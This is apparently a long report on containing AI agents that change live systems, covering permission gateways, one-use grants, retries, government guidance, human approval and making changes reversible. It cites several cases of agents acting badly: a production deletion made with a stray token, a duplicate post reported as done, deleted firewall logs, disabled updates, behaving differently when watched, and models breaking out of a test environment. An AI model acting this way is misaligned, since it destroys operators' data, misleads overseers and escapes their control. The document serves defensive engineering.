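NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and The Record reports that the traditional remedies do not apply to language models. The code of Hardy's compiler would use each of its two capabilities for its own purpose, whereas a model would choose between them by reading text, some of which an attacker may have written. Enforcement outside the model therefore keeps Hardy's narrow authority over a named object but has a separate service choose which authority to use. *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection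 Attacks*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes the NCSC post's author, who recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of prompt injection because no measure removes it entirely.

### OpenKedge: evaluate the change, then issue the credential

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) applies these ideas to cloud infrastructure. Under OpenKedge, an agent has no standing permission to change anything, so it submits an intent proposal, a structured statement of the result it wants, such as shutting down a server it believes is idle.

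OpenKedge then gathers facts that the agent may not have. AWS Config, a service that records a customer's cloud resources, provides a map of what depends on the server, and the load balancer reports how much traffic the server is handling. A policy engine receives these facts along with the caller, the action and the resource, and applies rules that people have written in a language called Cedar. It approves the proposal, rejects it or refers it to a person.

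Approval produces an execution contract, which He and Yu write as C = (a, r, t). The contract permits action a on resource r until time t. AWS's Security Token Service turns it into a temporary credential that works only on the named resource. If the agent malfunctions after approval, it can damage that resource but no other. OpenKedge links the proposal, the facts, the decision and the outcome with hashes, so an investigator can reconstruct why it allowed a change.

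The protection a rule provides depends on its exact wording. For example, one published rule forbids an agent to update a record if a person has changed it in the past hour and the agent's trust score, a running measure of its reliability, is below 0.8. The rule applies only when both conditions hold, so an agent with a score of 0.85 could overwrite a person's change a minute later unless another rule prevented it. When two callers propose incompatible changes, OpenKedge calculates a priority for each as α × authority + β × trust, where the operator sets the weights α and β. It rejects proposals that are too old and refers ties to a person.

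He and Yu tested OpenKedge in simulated infrastructure scenarios. In one, an agent proposed terminating a server that it thought was unused, but other services depended on it. In another, an agent proposed shrinking a cluster during peak traffic. OpenKedge rejected both proposals before any command reached the cloud. Both scenarios gave OpenKedge the fact that revealed the danger, so they do not show what happens when it doesn't know about a dependency. In a separate test with 10,000 concurrent proposals, repeated runs produced identical decisions. Policy evaluation took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system handled up to 3,200 changes per second on AWS machines. The speed is encouraging, but He and Yu do not report how often OpenKedge wrongly approves or refuses changes.

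The contract also leaves gaps. It limits the action, the resource and the time, but not how often the agent may act within that time. And the system's state can change between the check and the command.

### KedgeFlow: one exact action, once

He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, address both gaps in a later design. Their main example is draining a node, which means taking one machine of a cluster out of service. The agent never holds a credential for the cluster. A request goes through these steps:

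1. An adapter freezes the proposal, recording the action, the node, every parameter and the node's current version number.
2. An admission controller compares the proposal with policy and with evidence from sources that the operator has chosen to accept. Text such as "approved=true" in a tool's response does not count as approval.
3. A separate service issues a signed grant for that exact action. The grant names the caller, the target, the parameters, the gateway that may accept it and an expiry time.
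4. The agent presents the grant to the gateway, which compares it with the request. If the agent has altered the grant, the signature fails. If it has kept the grant but changed the node, the request no longer matches.
5. The gateway marks the permission as used, obtains the credential for the cluster, checks the current policy again and sends the command.
6. The cluster applies the change only if the node's version number is still the one in the grant.

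Two copies of an agent might present the same grant at the same time. KedgeFlow prevents double use by keeping a single allowance for each grant in a shared store, which checks and updates the allowance in one indivisible step. The first request claims the allowance, so the second fails. A replacement grant draws on the same allowance, so requesting one doesn't give the agent a second use. He and Yu prove that at most one attempt can succeed, provided that every command has to pass through the store and nobody restores an older copy of it. The proof does not cover a service that mistakenly creates two allowances for the same job.

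KedgeFlow's version check works fully only if the target checks the version in the same step as it makes the change. If a gateway checks just before sending the request, there is a short interval in which another program can change the resource. KedgeFlow also handles each resource separately, so two agents can each hold a valid grant to drain a different node of the same service. If the service has three nodes and needs two, draining both brings it down.

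He and Yu report that all 58 of their tests passed. In one set, 6,560 simultaneous attempts competed for 82 allowances, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance. In another, 32 copies of a request reached the gateway together and produced a single change. The gateway also refused forged approvals, altered targets and grants meant for another gateway. The tests ran on one workstation against a mock target, with a script playing the compromised agent and no language model involved. They did not cover a real cloud provider, the loss of a machine or recovery from a crash. He and Yu fairly describe the results as tests of the mechanism.

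### When a response never arrives

Networks sometimes lose the reply to a command. The agent sees a timeout and cannot tell whether the change took place, so it may make the change twice if it tries again or leave the job undone if it gives up.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) includes a trace in which Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn announcement twice, even though it checked before retrying. The first attempt returned a timeout, and the agent listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement and published it again. The first post had been delayed and appeared later, but the agent reported the task as complete. In another trace, GPT-6 Astra met the same fault and ended with a single post. These individual cases do not establish a failure rate, but the duplicate shows that checking before retrying is not enough when the first command may still take effect.

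The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. A service that supports such keys ignores a second request with the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key as a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a rounded timestamp. Every retry must reuse that key, because if the harness recalculated it after the rounded timestamp had changed, the service would treat the retry as a new request. In another of the Opus 5.5 traces, the agent attached a key to its first attempt, and its retry after a timeout did no harm.

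If the model has to choose the key, the outcome again depends on wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was described as "Alternative key string". Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times. The tasks were synthetic, but the description would not affect a harness that stores and reattaches the key.

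KedgeFlow treats a lost response as a third outcome, Unknown, alongside success and failure. The allowance stays used, so the agent cannot retry on the old permission. In the test, the mock target made the change and then returned an error. When the agent repeated its request under a new identifier, the gateway refused it. Only an observation that matches the original attempt can turn Unknown into a confirmed change. A new attempt needs evidence about the first one and a fresh approval. The drawback is delay, because an outcome can stay unknown indefinitely if the target offers no reliable way to check it.

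### A request to delete a storage volume

Suppose the online shop has adopted all of these measures. An engineer asks the agent to delete the storage volume left over from a spring load test. The correct volume is vol-17, in staging. If all goes well, the agent proposes deleting vol-17, the policy engine finds nothing attached to it, and the gateway sends one command. The table shows what happens when something goes wrong.

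| What goes wrong | What stops the deletion | What that check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a production volume | The policy for this task, or a staging credential that production rejects | Separate accounts for staging and production |
| The agent proposes vol-18, which a running service uses | The check against current system state | An accurate map of dependencies |
| The agent gets approval for vol-17, then requests vol-18 | The comparison of request and grant | A gateway that alone holds the credential |
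| A colleague attaches vol-17 to a service after approval | The version check at the target | A provider that tests the version as it deletes |
| The response is lost, a colleague creates a new vol-17, and the agent repeats the command | The single-use allowance | One allowance for each job |
| The agent finds an old full-access token in a file and calls the provider directly | Nothing in the gateway | A provider that refuses every caller except the gateway |
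| The agent proposes vol-19, an idle staging volume with the only copy of a colleague's results | Nothing | A rule that somebody thought to write |

A stray token, as in the PocketOS case, can give an agent a way around the gateway, so the gateway protects little until the operator has found and closed the other routes. In KedgeFlow's tests, all three attempts to bypass the gateway failed, but a real company has administrators' laptops, old scripts and forgotten keys to track down.

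### Permitted actions that are still wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a deletion can pass every check and still not be what the engineer meant, as with vol-19 and orders-test.

In one KedgeFlow test, He and Yu gave the system a deliberately permissive policy and had the scripted agent request a harmful drain. The request received a valid grant, passed every check and took effect. OpenKedge's "end-to-end mutation correctness" has the same limit. It guarantees only that every change follows from an approved proposal, so a bad change counts as correct if the policy approved the proposal for it.

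Defenders of external limits can reply that the mistake is now much smaller. An agent with permission for one volume can lose only that volume, while the PocketOS agent's token covered an entire account. An operator can also forbid some wrong actions, for instance with a rule that no agent may delete a volume unless it has a recent copy and its owner consents, which would have saved vol-19. A model's judgement can fail too, and if the agent has broad permissions, nothing else contains the error.

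This reply is convincing for routine work with a known target. It is much weaker for an agent that repairs faults in production, because nobody can list in advance which servers it will have to restart or which settings it will have to change. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's necessary actions are not fully predictable, but they do not answer the question in their draft. An operator who needs that agent to work will widen its permissions, which increases the damage it could do.

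### The cost of writing the rules

Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them current. OpenKedge relies on handwritten rules, which, as He and Yu acknowledge, require people to foresee what might go wrong. Hardy's experience suggests that such rules tend to multiply. The last time he wrote down Tymshare's conditions for letting a program open a file, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission made some previously secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one.

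Rose and colleagues expect an initial tuning period in which the system refuses requests that it should allow. They also warn that an administrator's mistake in the policy engine can disrupt the whole organisation, and that an outage of the decision point can stop everyone's work. This is awkward for an infrastructure agent, because it may have to repair the same outage that took down the policy engine. KedgeFlow refuses new commands whenever its store is unavailable.

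Operators can limit the work involved by starting with the few commands that destroy things. A company can require a grant for deleting volumes without first writing a detailed policy for reading logs. Deriving permissions from each task would save more labour, but if a language model derives them, it can misread the task. Both aiAuthZ and OpenKedge add only a small delay to each command. Staff time is the larger expense, but neither of He and Yu's papers measures it, so operators have no good estimate of what such a system costs to run.

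### Whether agents leave time for a check

Some security vendors argue that agents undermine zero trust. According to HashiCorp's *From zero trust to continuous trust*, older systems had natural moments for checking trust, such as logging in a user or issuing a token. An agent requests access, uses it and moves on within fractions of a second, leaving no pause to reconsider whether to trust it.

The argument works against systems that check a caller only once, at login, but less well against zero trust as Rose and colleagues describe it, which allows a new decision whenever a caller modifies a resource. An agent's work also consists of separate tool calls, and a gateway can hold any of them until a decision is made. HashiCorp similarly recommends checking each action, and it sells products that do this.

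A more serious difficulty is that one tool call can contain many actions. An agent with access to a command line can write a script that deletes a thousand files and run it with a single request. He and Yu note that their exact grants require a fixed set of actions, and that a command-line tool may not confine an agent to one. The operator can replace the command line with narrower tools, one for each permitted change, but the agent then loses some of the flexibility that made it useful. Otherwise, the storage system or cloud interface that receives the individual deletions has to check them. Each deletion may be permissible by itself, so a policy engine has to count them to detect that the agent is emptying the disk.

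## The case for confining agents to low-risk work

Limits enforced outside the model do not stop an agent from running a permitted command that nobody wanted. An operator can limit the damage from such mistakes by giving the agent only work in which a wrong command does little harm. Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, took this position in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

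The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a pointless process may be safer than automating it. They offer this as advice for an immature technology. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), kept the low-risk rule when it was revised in September.

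An operator can follow this advice without knowing how often agents go wrong. The online shop cannot measure the chance that its agent will pick the wrong database next month, but it can tell that an agent limited to drafting incident reports will not be able to delete any database.

### Five kinds of risk in one patching job

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than its work needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
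- **Design and configuration:** the operator sets the agent up insecurely, for example by checking its permissions only once, at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent misreads an instruction, finds a harmful shortcut to its goal or obeys an attacker.
- **Structure:** a fault in one agent, tool or outside component spreads to the others connected to it.
- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct which decision caused an outcome, or say who answers for it.

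In one of their scenarios, a company uses an agent to install security patches and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to patch every device and also to clean up the firewall logs, which record the traffic that the company's network filters allowed or blocked. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

The agencies use this scenario to illustrate behaviour risk, but most of the other risk groups apply too. Patching does not require write access to everything, and nobody had set up the agent to check who was asking. Without the logs, investigators may not be able to tell what the insider did on the network. Structural risk would arise if other agents relied on the patching agent's reports.

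Installing patches sounds like the routine work that the agencies consider suitable for agents, so the low-risk rule alone might not have saved the logs. The same guidance has a narrower rule that would have saved them, under which operators hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it.

### Extending autonomy in stages

The agencies see minor jobs as a starting point for agents. They recommend starting an agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or with a restricted set of commands, evaluating it continuously, and widening its access as the results justify it. If the agent fails, the operator removes some of that access.

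The UK's NCSC published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In one example from the advice, reported in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, an organisation might first run its agents during office hours, when more staff can watch them, and extend the work to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The organisation should also be able to halt an agent at once, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program.

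The shop could begin with an agent that reads logs and suggests repairs, then let it change staging, and later let it restart production servers with an engineer's approval. It is hard to decide when the agent is ready for the next stage. If an agent completes 300 independent jobs without a serious error, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent, because an agent with that rate has a 5 percent chance of a clean record (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the later jobs resemble the earlier ones. The agencies note that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, so an agent that behaves well while staff watch it may not behave the same way when they are absent.

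### Approval by agents and by people

The agencies recommend that several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes runs, and that a person also approve any action with high stakes. Operators should sort actions by their potential impact, likelihood and ease of reversal. The agencies' examples of actions that need a human checkpoint include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records.

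The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, one that wrongly believed a deletion was harmless would also conclude that it didn't need to ask for approval.

Agreement among agents is weaker evidence that a command is safe than it may appear. If three agents each miss one bad command in ten and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same command once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three run on the same model and consult the same outdated map of the shop's systems, they will tend to miss the same commands, and the combined rate could stay close to one in ten. The agencies' account of structural risk also describes agents that accept another agent's invented output as true, and a compromised agent that exploits the consensus mechanism. An operator who relies on agreement should therefore use different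 models and give them separate sources of information.

The UK advice distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves an action beforehand, from a human *on* the loop, who watches and can intervene. Watching works only when a person can react faster than the harm develops. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions. A person watching the PocketOS agent would have had almost no chance to stop its nine-second deletion.

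### What an approval request must show

The Five Eyes guidance gives more detail on when to ask for approval than on what to show the reviewer. The incidents described earlier suggest that the reviewer should see the target named in terms a person would recognise. Neither the PocketOS request nor "terraform destroy" named its target this way, so a reviewer who saw only the command would not have known what they were approving.

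Suppose the shop's agent proposes to delete orders-test, a database the refunds page still uses. The table compares two ways the agent could ask the engineer about the deletion.

| What the reviewer needs | A request that hides the mistake | A request that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target | "The old test database" | orders-test, with its full identifier and its owner |
| Environment | Not stated | Production |
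| Effects | "Frees storage space" | The refunds page used this database four minutes ago and will stop working |
| Route back | "Backups are on" | The latest separate copy is a week old; restoring it takes two hours and loses a week of refunds |
| Time to decide | "Approve?" | Nothing runs without an answer; the request expires at 17:00, and waiting until tomorrow does no harm |

The harness should collect these facts from the cloud provider and the monitoring system, because the agent's description may repeat the error that led to the request. If the PocketOS agent had written an approval request, it would probably have said that the deletion affected only staging.

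The reviewer should be able to see from the time limit how long they have to investigate and what the consequences of waiting will be. The limit also stops someone from using an approval in the evening that was given in the morning, before a colleague connected the database to something else. If nobody answers, the agent should stop, in line with the agencies' advice that an uncertain agent halt and refer the matter to a person. These measures help only if the reviewer reads the request, which people who approve dozens a day may not do.

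### Operational technology

The case for confinement is strongest in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as wastewater pumps or dam gates. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies, warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because the models may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The document uses "safety" to mean functional safety, the protection of people and property from the equipment.

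A wrong command to physical equipment can do damage that restoring a backup cannot undo. If an agent opens the wrong valve and untreated sewage reaches a river, closing the valve will not remove the sewage. Timing also matters more, because a controller may have to respond within a fixed fraction of a second, and CISA warns that AI systems may not meet such deadlines. When AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators notice it. CISA therefore advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. If AI updates the control logic, readings from other sensors or preset safety thresholds should trigger human involvement.

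Many of these services also have to run continuously, so a plant must be able to operate without its AI. CISA recommends a fallback to traditional automation or manual control, with defined thresholds for switching over. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports similar advice from October 2026. It describes how an attacker can leave a plant without its agent by using up the provider's limit on how much text the customer's AI can process. Manual control requires staff who still know how to operate the plant. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose those skills, and it suggests training them to check the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses.

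Many plants have a separate safety system that shuts equipment down when a reading passes a limit, for example by closing a fuel line when the pressure rises too high. An agent must not be able to weaken this system. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. In a plant, the same reasoning could lead an agent to disable a safety shutdown. False alarms can also do harm, because they can stop production needlessly, which costs money, and distract operators, which can cause accidents.

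Stopping to ask for help is also less safe for an agent in a plant than for one in a data centre. A database stays as it is while the shop's agent waits for approval to delete it, but equipment keeps heating up while an agent that controls cooling waits for approval. Engineers therefore have to work out a safe state for each process, and CISA wants them to add the new ways an AI system can fail to their existing safety procedures.

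CISA prefers to keep language models away from the controls. Predictive models may work close to the machines, for instance to spot unusual readings, while language models typically work in the business network on exported data. The plant sends data out but gives the AI system no standing connection back in. In CISA's example, a fictional system predicts generator failures 30 days in advance, and people schedule the repairs. CISA names the risk that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed warning could be more expensive, so the plant would still need its ordinary inspections.

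### When a low-risk task stops being low-risk

A task's risk depends on its surroundings, which can change even if the agent doesn't. Deleting orders-test was harmless until a colleague connected it to the refunds page. The agencies describe a similar change around a procurement agent whose permissions the organisation evaluates only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments.

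The agencies' remedy is to check permission at every use. That deals with outdated permissions, but somebody still has to know that the refunds page depends on the database. Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, discussed this problem in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, NCSC has outlined a way to estimate how risky a defensive action is, and the safest actions often consist of advising a person. Chismon said more research is needed to prove that "low-risk" actions really are low-risk. For example, he asked whether AI could use traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. Without such proof, a defender who blocks an apparently unused route may cut off a supplier that connects once a year.

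An agent can also use harmful means to complete a harmless task. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI had asked several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to complete a benchmark of cyber skills. The models looked for the solution outside their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test is little evidence of how often deployed agents do this. But it shows that operators have to limit what an agent can reach as well as what it is asked to do.

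### What confinement costs

An agent that may only advise cannot restart a failed server overnight. This restriction hurts security teams most, because attackers do not limit their agents in the same way. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's warning that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep pace. In September, Martin noted that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software patches. On 30 November, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving agent-driven attack tools, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

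John Harmon of Elastic, a security software company, told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, and that purely human processes could not keep up. Elastic benefits if customers automate their defences, but eight minutes leaves little time to find an authorised manager. CISA's more conventional recommendations included naming in advance the staff who may contain an attack. An operator could also authorise the agent in advance to take a single reversible action, such as disconnecting an infected laptop, without giving it general control of the network.

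Restricting an agent need not make it worse at its job. In *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026), Lin, Zhang and colleagues built 240 simulated tasks, half in the liquid cooling of a data centre and half in a power grid. They defined five levels of access. At the lowest, the agent received only the task. Higher levels added manuals and sensor readings, then the system's structure, and finally a simulator for testing plans. The agent, GPT-5.4, started each task at the level that had worked best for similar tasks and received full access only if it failed its own check.

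In liquid cooling, this method scored 0.715 out of 1, against 0.652 with full access from the start. In the power grid, full access did better, at 0.806 against 0.782. A cruder method that started with no access and widened it step by step scored 0.742 in the grid and took more than five times as long as full access. How much an operator loses by confining an agent therefore depends on the system and on how well the operator chooses the starting point. The access levels differed mostly in information and analytical tools, so the experiment does not measure what an operator loses by barring an agent from changing a live system.

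Lin and colleagues also widened access in response to failure, whereas the Five Eyes agencies would reduce it. Either policy can make sense, depending on why the agent failed. An agent that fails because it lacks a sensor reading needs more information, while one that has restarted the wrong server should lose permission to restart servers. An operator can let an agent read more data without giving it more permission to make changes.

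### Agents already in critical infrastructure

The Five Eyes agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but they open their guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. An operator who already depends on such an agent cannot comply just by declining to adopt one. The agencies also set rules for high-stakes actions, partly because an agent can encounter one in the middle of a minor task, as the PocketOS agent did. They ask for oversight that stops an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities on its own.

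The UK's interim advice is closer to current practice. It allows for agents that make decisions in production with little or no human intervention, and recommends that organisations match their controls to that autonomy. For higher-risk uses, it recommends human oversight, technically enforced limits and named people responsible for the agent. This is more useful to a company whose agent already repairs live servers, but it loses the main advantage of confinement, because the company again has to judge whether its controls are good enough.

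### Security controls built for people

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Agents run on ordinary computers and networks, so established measures such as access management, monitoring and incident response still apply. A separate AI team might also miss a fault that passes from an agent into an ordinary database. But the agencies concede in their guidance that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents.

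The two statements are compatible if organisations keep the frameworks and rewrite some of the rules inside them. David Soto, security chief at Trellix, argues for this in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* He wants regulators to amend existing policies to specify how they apply when an agent does the work, and calls the US government's efforts so far "barely starting". CISA notes that international technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary IT, which leaves a further gap for operational technology.

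A network rule that blocks staging from production works the same way for an engineer and an agent, but a policy such as "use your judgement before deleting records" does not, because it relies on an employee's common sense and fear of losing a job. Staged autonomy has a similar weakness. It resembles a probation period, in which a manager gradually trusts a new engineer with more, and the engineer who passes is the same person who did the work. An agent's developer may replace the underlying model while the agent keeps its name and credentials, and the old model's record does not show how the new one will behave. An operator who changes the model should therefore return the agent to an earlier stage and test it again before restoring its access.

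## The case for making changes reversible

Permission checks and staged autonomy are meant to prevent wrong commands from running. Advocates of reversible changes assume that some will run anyway, so they focus on how quickly and completely the operator can recover. The operator doesn't have to predict the mistake, because a good backup can restore the orders database whether an agent misread a request or an engineer approved the wrong name.

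Engineers had reason to assume mistakes would happen long before AI agents existed. Gray (1981), who worked at Tandem Computers, estimated in *The Transaction Concept* that the company's designs could make systems appear to fail only once in decades or centuries. In practice, systems failed every few months or years, because operators made about one error a year and customers' programs produced several more. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, cite studies that attribute roughly 20 to 50 percent of outages to operator error.

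When a change is reversible, the person in charge can also check it by its result. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that produces it. An engineer may miss a wrong name in a delete command but will soon hear that the refunds page is down.

### Transactions and sagas

A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no effect. If a bank's computer fails after taking money from one account and before adding it to another, the database puts the money back. It can do this because it logs the old and new value of each record it changes.

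Gray sorted the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, do not need to be undone. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can be undone using the log. Real actions, such as paying out cash from a machine, cannot be undone.

His rule is to delay real actions until the transaction commits, which is when everything else has succeeded and the result becomes final. An agent that changes a price and emails customers about it should therefore send the emails last, so that nobody receives a false announcement if the price change fails.

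After a transaction commits, the operator can only correct it with another transaction, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. His example is a travel agency that books a flight, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels. The agency cannot erase the airline's records, so it has to cancel each booking. Gray proposes that each completed step should record the action that would offset it, so that the agency has a list of these actions ready if the customer cancels. As a last resort, the recorded action could be to ask a person for help.

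Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed this idea in *SAGAS* for long-running transactions that delay shorter ones. They split a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and let other work run in between. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

Suppose an agent is replacing an online shop's checkout server. It creates a new server, copies the settings, redirects customers and then deletes the old server. Because the deletion comes last, the agent can still send customers back to the old server and remove the new one if the new one rejects payments. This kind of process, in which completed steps are undone if a later one fails, is called a saga. Its intermediate states are visible, so some customers will have seen their payments fail before the agent switched them back.

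### Undo for operators

Restoring an old copy removes a mistake but also erases everything that happened after it. Brown and Patterson built an email server that avoids this loss in three steps, which they call rewind, repair and replay.

Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter badly and it discards real messages. The operator first restores all of the server's storage from a copy made before the change. The operator then makes the repair, which can be any change, including installing a new version of the mail software. Finally, the system replays every delivery and user request since the copy, this time with the corrected filter in place. Replay works because a separate program in front of the server has recorded what people asked for, such as "delete this message", instead of the resulting data.

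Replay can contradict what users have already seen. If the repaired filter removes a message that somebody has read, the system leaves a note in the mailbox explaining why. Brown and Patterson also delayed the final notice that a message could not be delivered, typically by four hours. An operator who fixed the fault within that time could still deliver the message before its sender received a false rejection and acted on it.

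In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took just under ten minutes. The storage hardware could restore an old copy in about eight seconds, but only by destroying all the later copies, so the operator could not have undone the rewind. The server then replayed requests about 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived at peak load. The log needed about 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users.

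Email suits this method because it has a small set of standard requests and people tolerate late messages. A shop that replayed a day of orders would also have to stop its payment provider from charging every card again.

### What counts as reversible

Whether an action is reversible depends on which effects matter to the operator, the deadline for undoing them and the budget. The deletion at PocketOS was reversible if the company needed its records back within a week, but not if Saturday's staff needed to know who had booked a car.

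The time allowed for undoing a change includes the time it takes to notice the mistake. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and the provider keeps it for 48 hours, an engineer who finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday is 15 hours too late to restore it.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, sorts the effects of tools into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. For an operator, it helps to separate changes that stay reversible from those that can be undone only for a limited time.

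| Class | Example at the shop | What the operator can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully restorable | The agent cuts the checkout servers from six to two | Set the number back to six | Some customers had slow pages |
| Restorable for a limited period | The agent deletes data that the provider keeps for 48 hours | Cancel the deletion in time | Nothing, or a permanent loss after the deadline |
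| Only compensable | The agent sends customers a message with the wrong price | Send a correction and honour some orders | Customers have read the first message |
| Only compensable | The agent revokes the key that a courier firm uses to log in | Issue a new key | Pick-ups that failed in the meantime |
| Permanent | The agent publishes a secret, such as the database password | Change the password | Whatever strangers copied first |

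The same command can belong in different classes. Deleting data is permanent if no other copy exists. Revoking a login key is an inconvenience, but destroying the only key to an encrypted database makes its contents permanently unreadable. A system that classifies actions by command name will therefore misclassify some.

### From preview to automatic rollback

Suppose the shop's agent has to install a new version of the checkout program, which also reorganises the orders database and deletes an old table. Operators have several ways to keep such a change recoverable, described below roughly in the order they would use them.

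A **preview**, or dry run, shows what a command would do without doing it. Patil and colleagues point out that AWS and Kubernetes (a widely used system for running programs across many machines) already offer dry runs for some commands, and they suggest showing people the result for approval. A preview can reveal that the agent is about to delete the wrong table, if somebody reads it before the command runs. At DataTalks.Club, the agent was already creating duplicates while the owner read Terraform's plan. A preview also cannot show how customers will react to the new version.

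A **snapshot** records the state of a disk, database or setting just before the change. It covers only what the operator controls. Sah and colleagues left snapshots out of their main comparison partly because an agent cannot snapshot a remote payment service.

Restoring a snapshot also erases changes that other people have made since. Say the shop has 100 kettles in stock and the agent wrongly subtracts 10, leaving 90. A customer then buys one, leaving 89. Restoring the snapshot brings the figure back to 100, although only 99 kettles remain. Adding 10 to the current figure gives the correct total. Gray described this solution and noted that it works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. If the agent had rewritten a product description and a colleague had then edited it, no similar calculation could undo the agent's change and keep the colleague's.

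**Delayed deletion** hides an object at first and destroys it later, as with Railway's 48-hour delay. This doesn't protect against a command that overwrites records or deletes a database's contents without deleting the database itself. The hidden data also keeps taking up space that the agent may have been asked to free.

An **isolated backup** is a copy in a separate account that the agent's credential cannot reach. It can still be out of date, and if the agent corrupts records without anyone noticing, later backups will contain the corrupted records too. The operator therefore needs to keep copies from several dates, and may have to delete customers' data from them where the law requires it.

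With a **gradual release**, the shop sends perhaps 5 percent of its customers to the new checkout program before the rest. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) calls such methods approximate and reactive, because they alert an operator only after something has gone wrong. If both versions share a database, the damage can also spread beyond the 5 percent. A bad write from that group can corrupt a record that everyone uses, and deleting the old table affects all customers at once.

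A **health check** compares measurements such as failed payments and response times with their normal levels. It misses any harm that nobody measures. If the new version deletes last year's refund records, checkout may still work normally, and the loss may go unnoticed until a customer asks about a refund.

**Automatic rollback** restores the earlier state when a health check fails. In the test system that Odmark and colleagues built, a controller takes a snapshot before a risky change, watches the service for some seconds afterwards and reverts the change if the service gets worse. After two reverts in the same scenario, a third attempt waits for human review. The controller handles one resource at a time, so it would not restore a checkout program and its database together. It would also miss damage that builds up over an hour, because it stops watching after seconds. The experiments tested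 whether records of past incidents help an agent, so they do not measure how much damage the rollback prevented.

### GoEX: an undo for each action

GoEX, released by Patil and colleagues in 2024, was an early attempt to build undo into the software that runs an agent's commands. It covers databases, files and requests to online services, and offers two kinds of undo for databases and files.

Under the first approach, a language model writes a reverse command for each action. If the action adds a column to a table, the reverse command removes it. This approach lets several users work at the same time. GoEX can test the pair in a container by running the action and then the reverse command on a small stand-in for the database. But the model also writes the stand-in and the test, so if it has overlooked that another table depends on the column, the reverse command, the stand-in and the test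 may all contain the same oversight.

The second kind relies on established software. GoEX leaves a database transaction open until the user accepts the result or cancels it, and it keeps versions of files in git. This gives a much firmer guarantee, but an open transaction can make other users wait, and versions of large folders take up a lot of storage.

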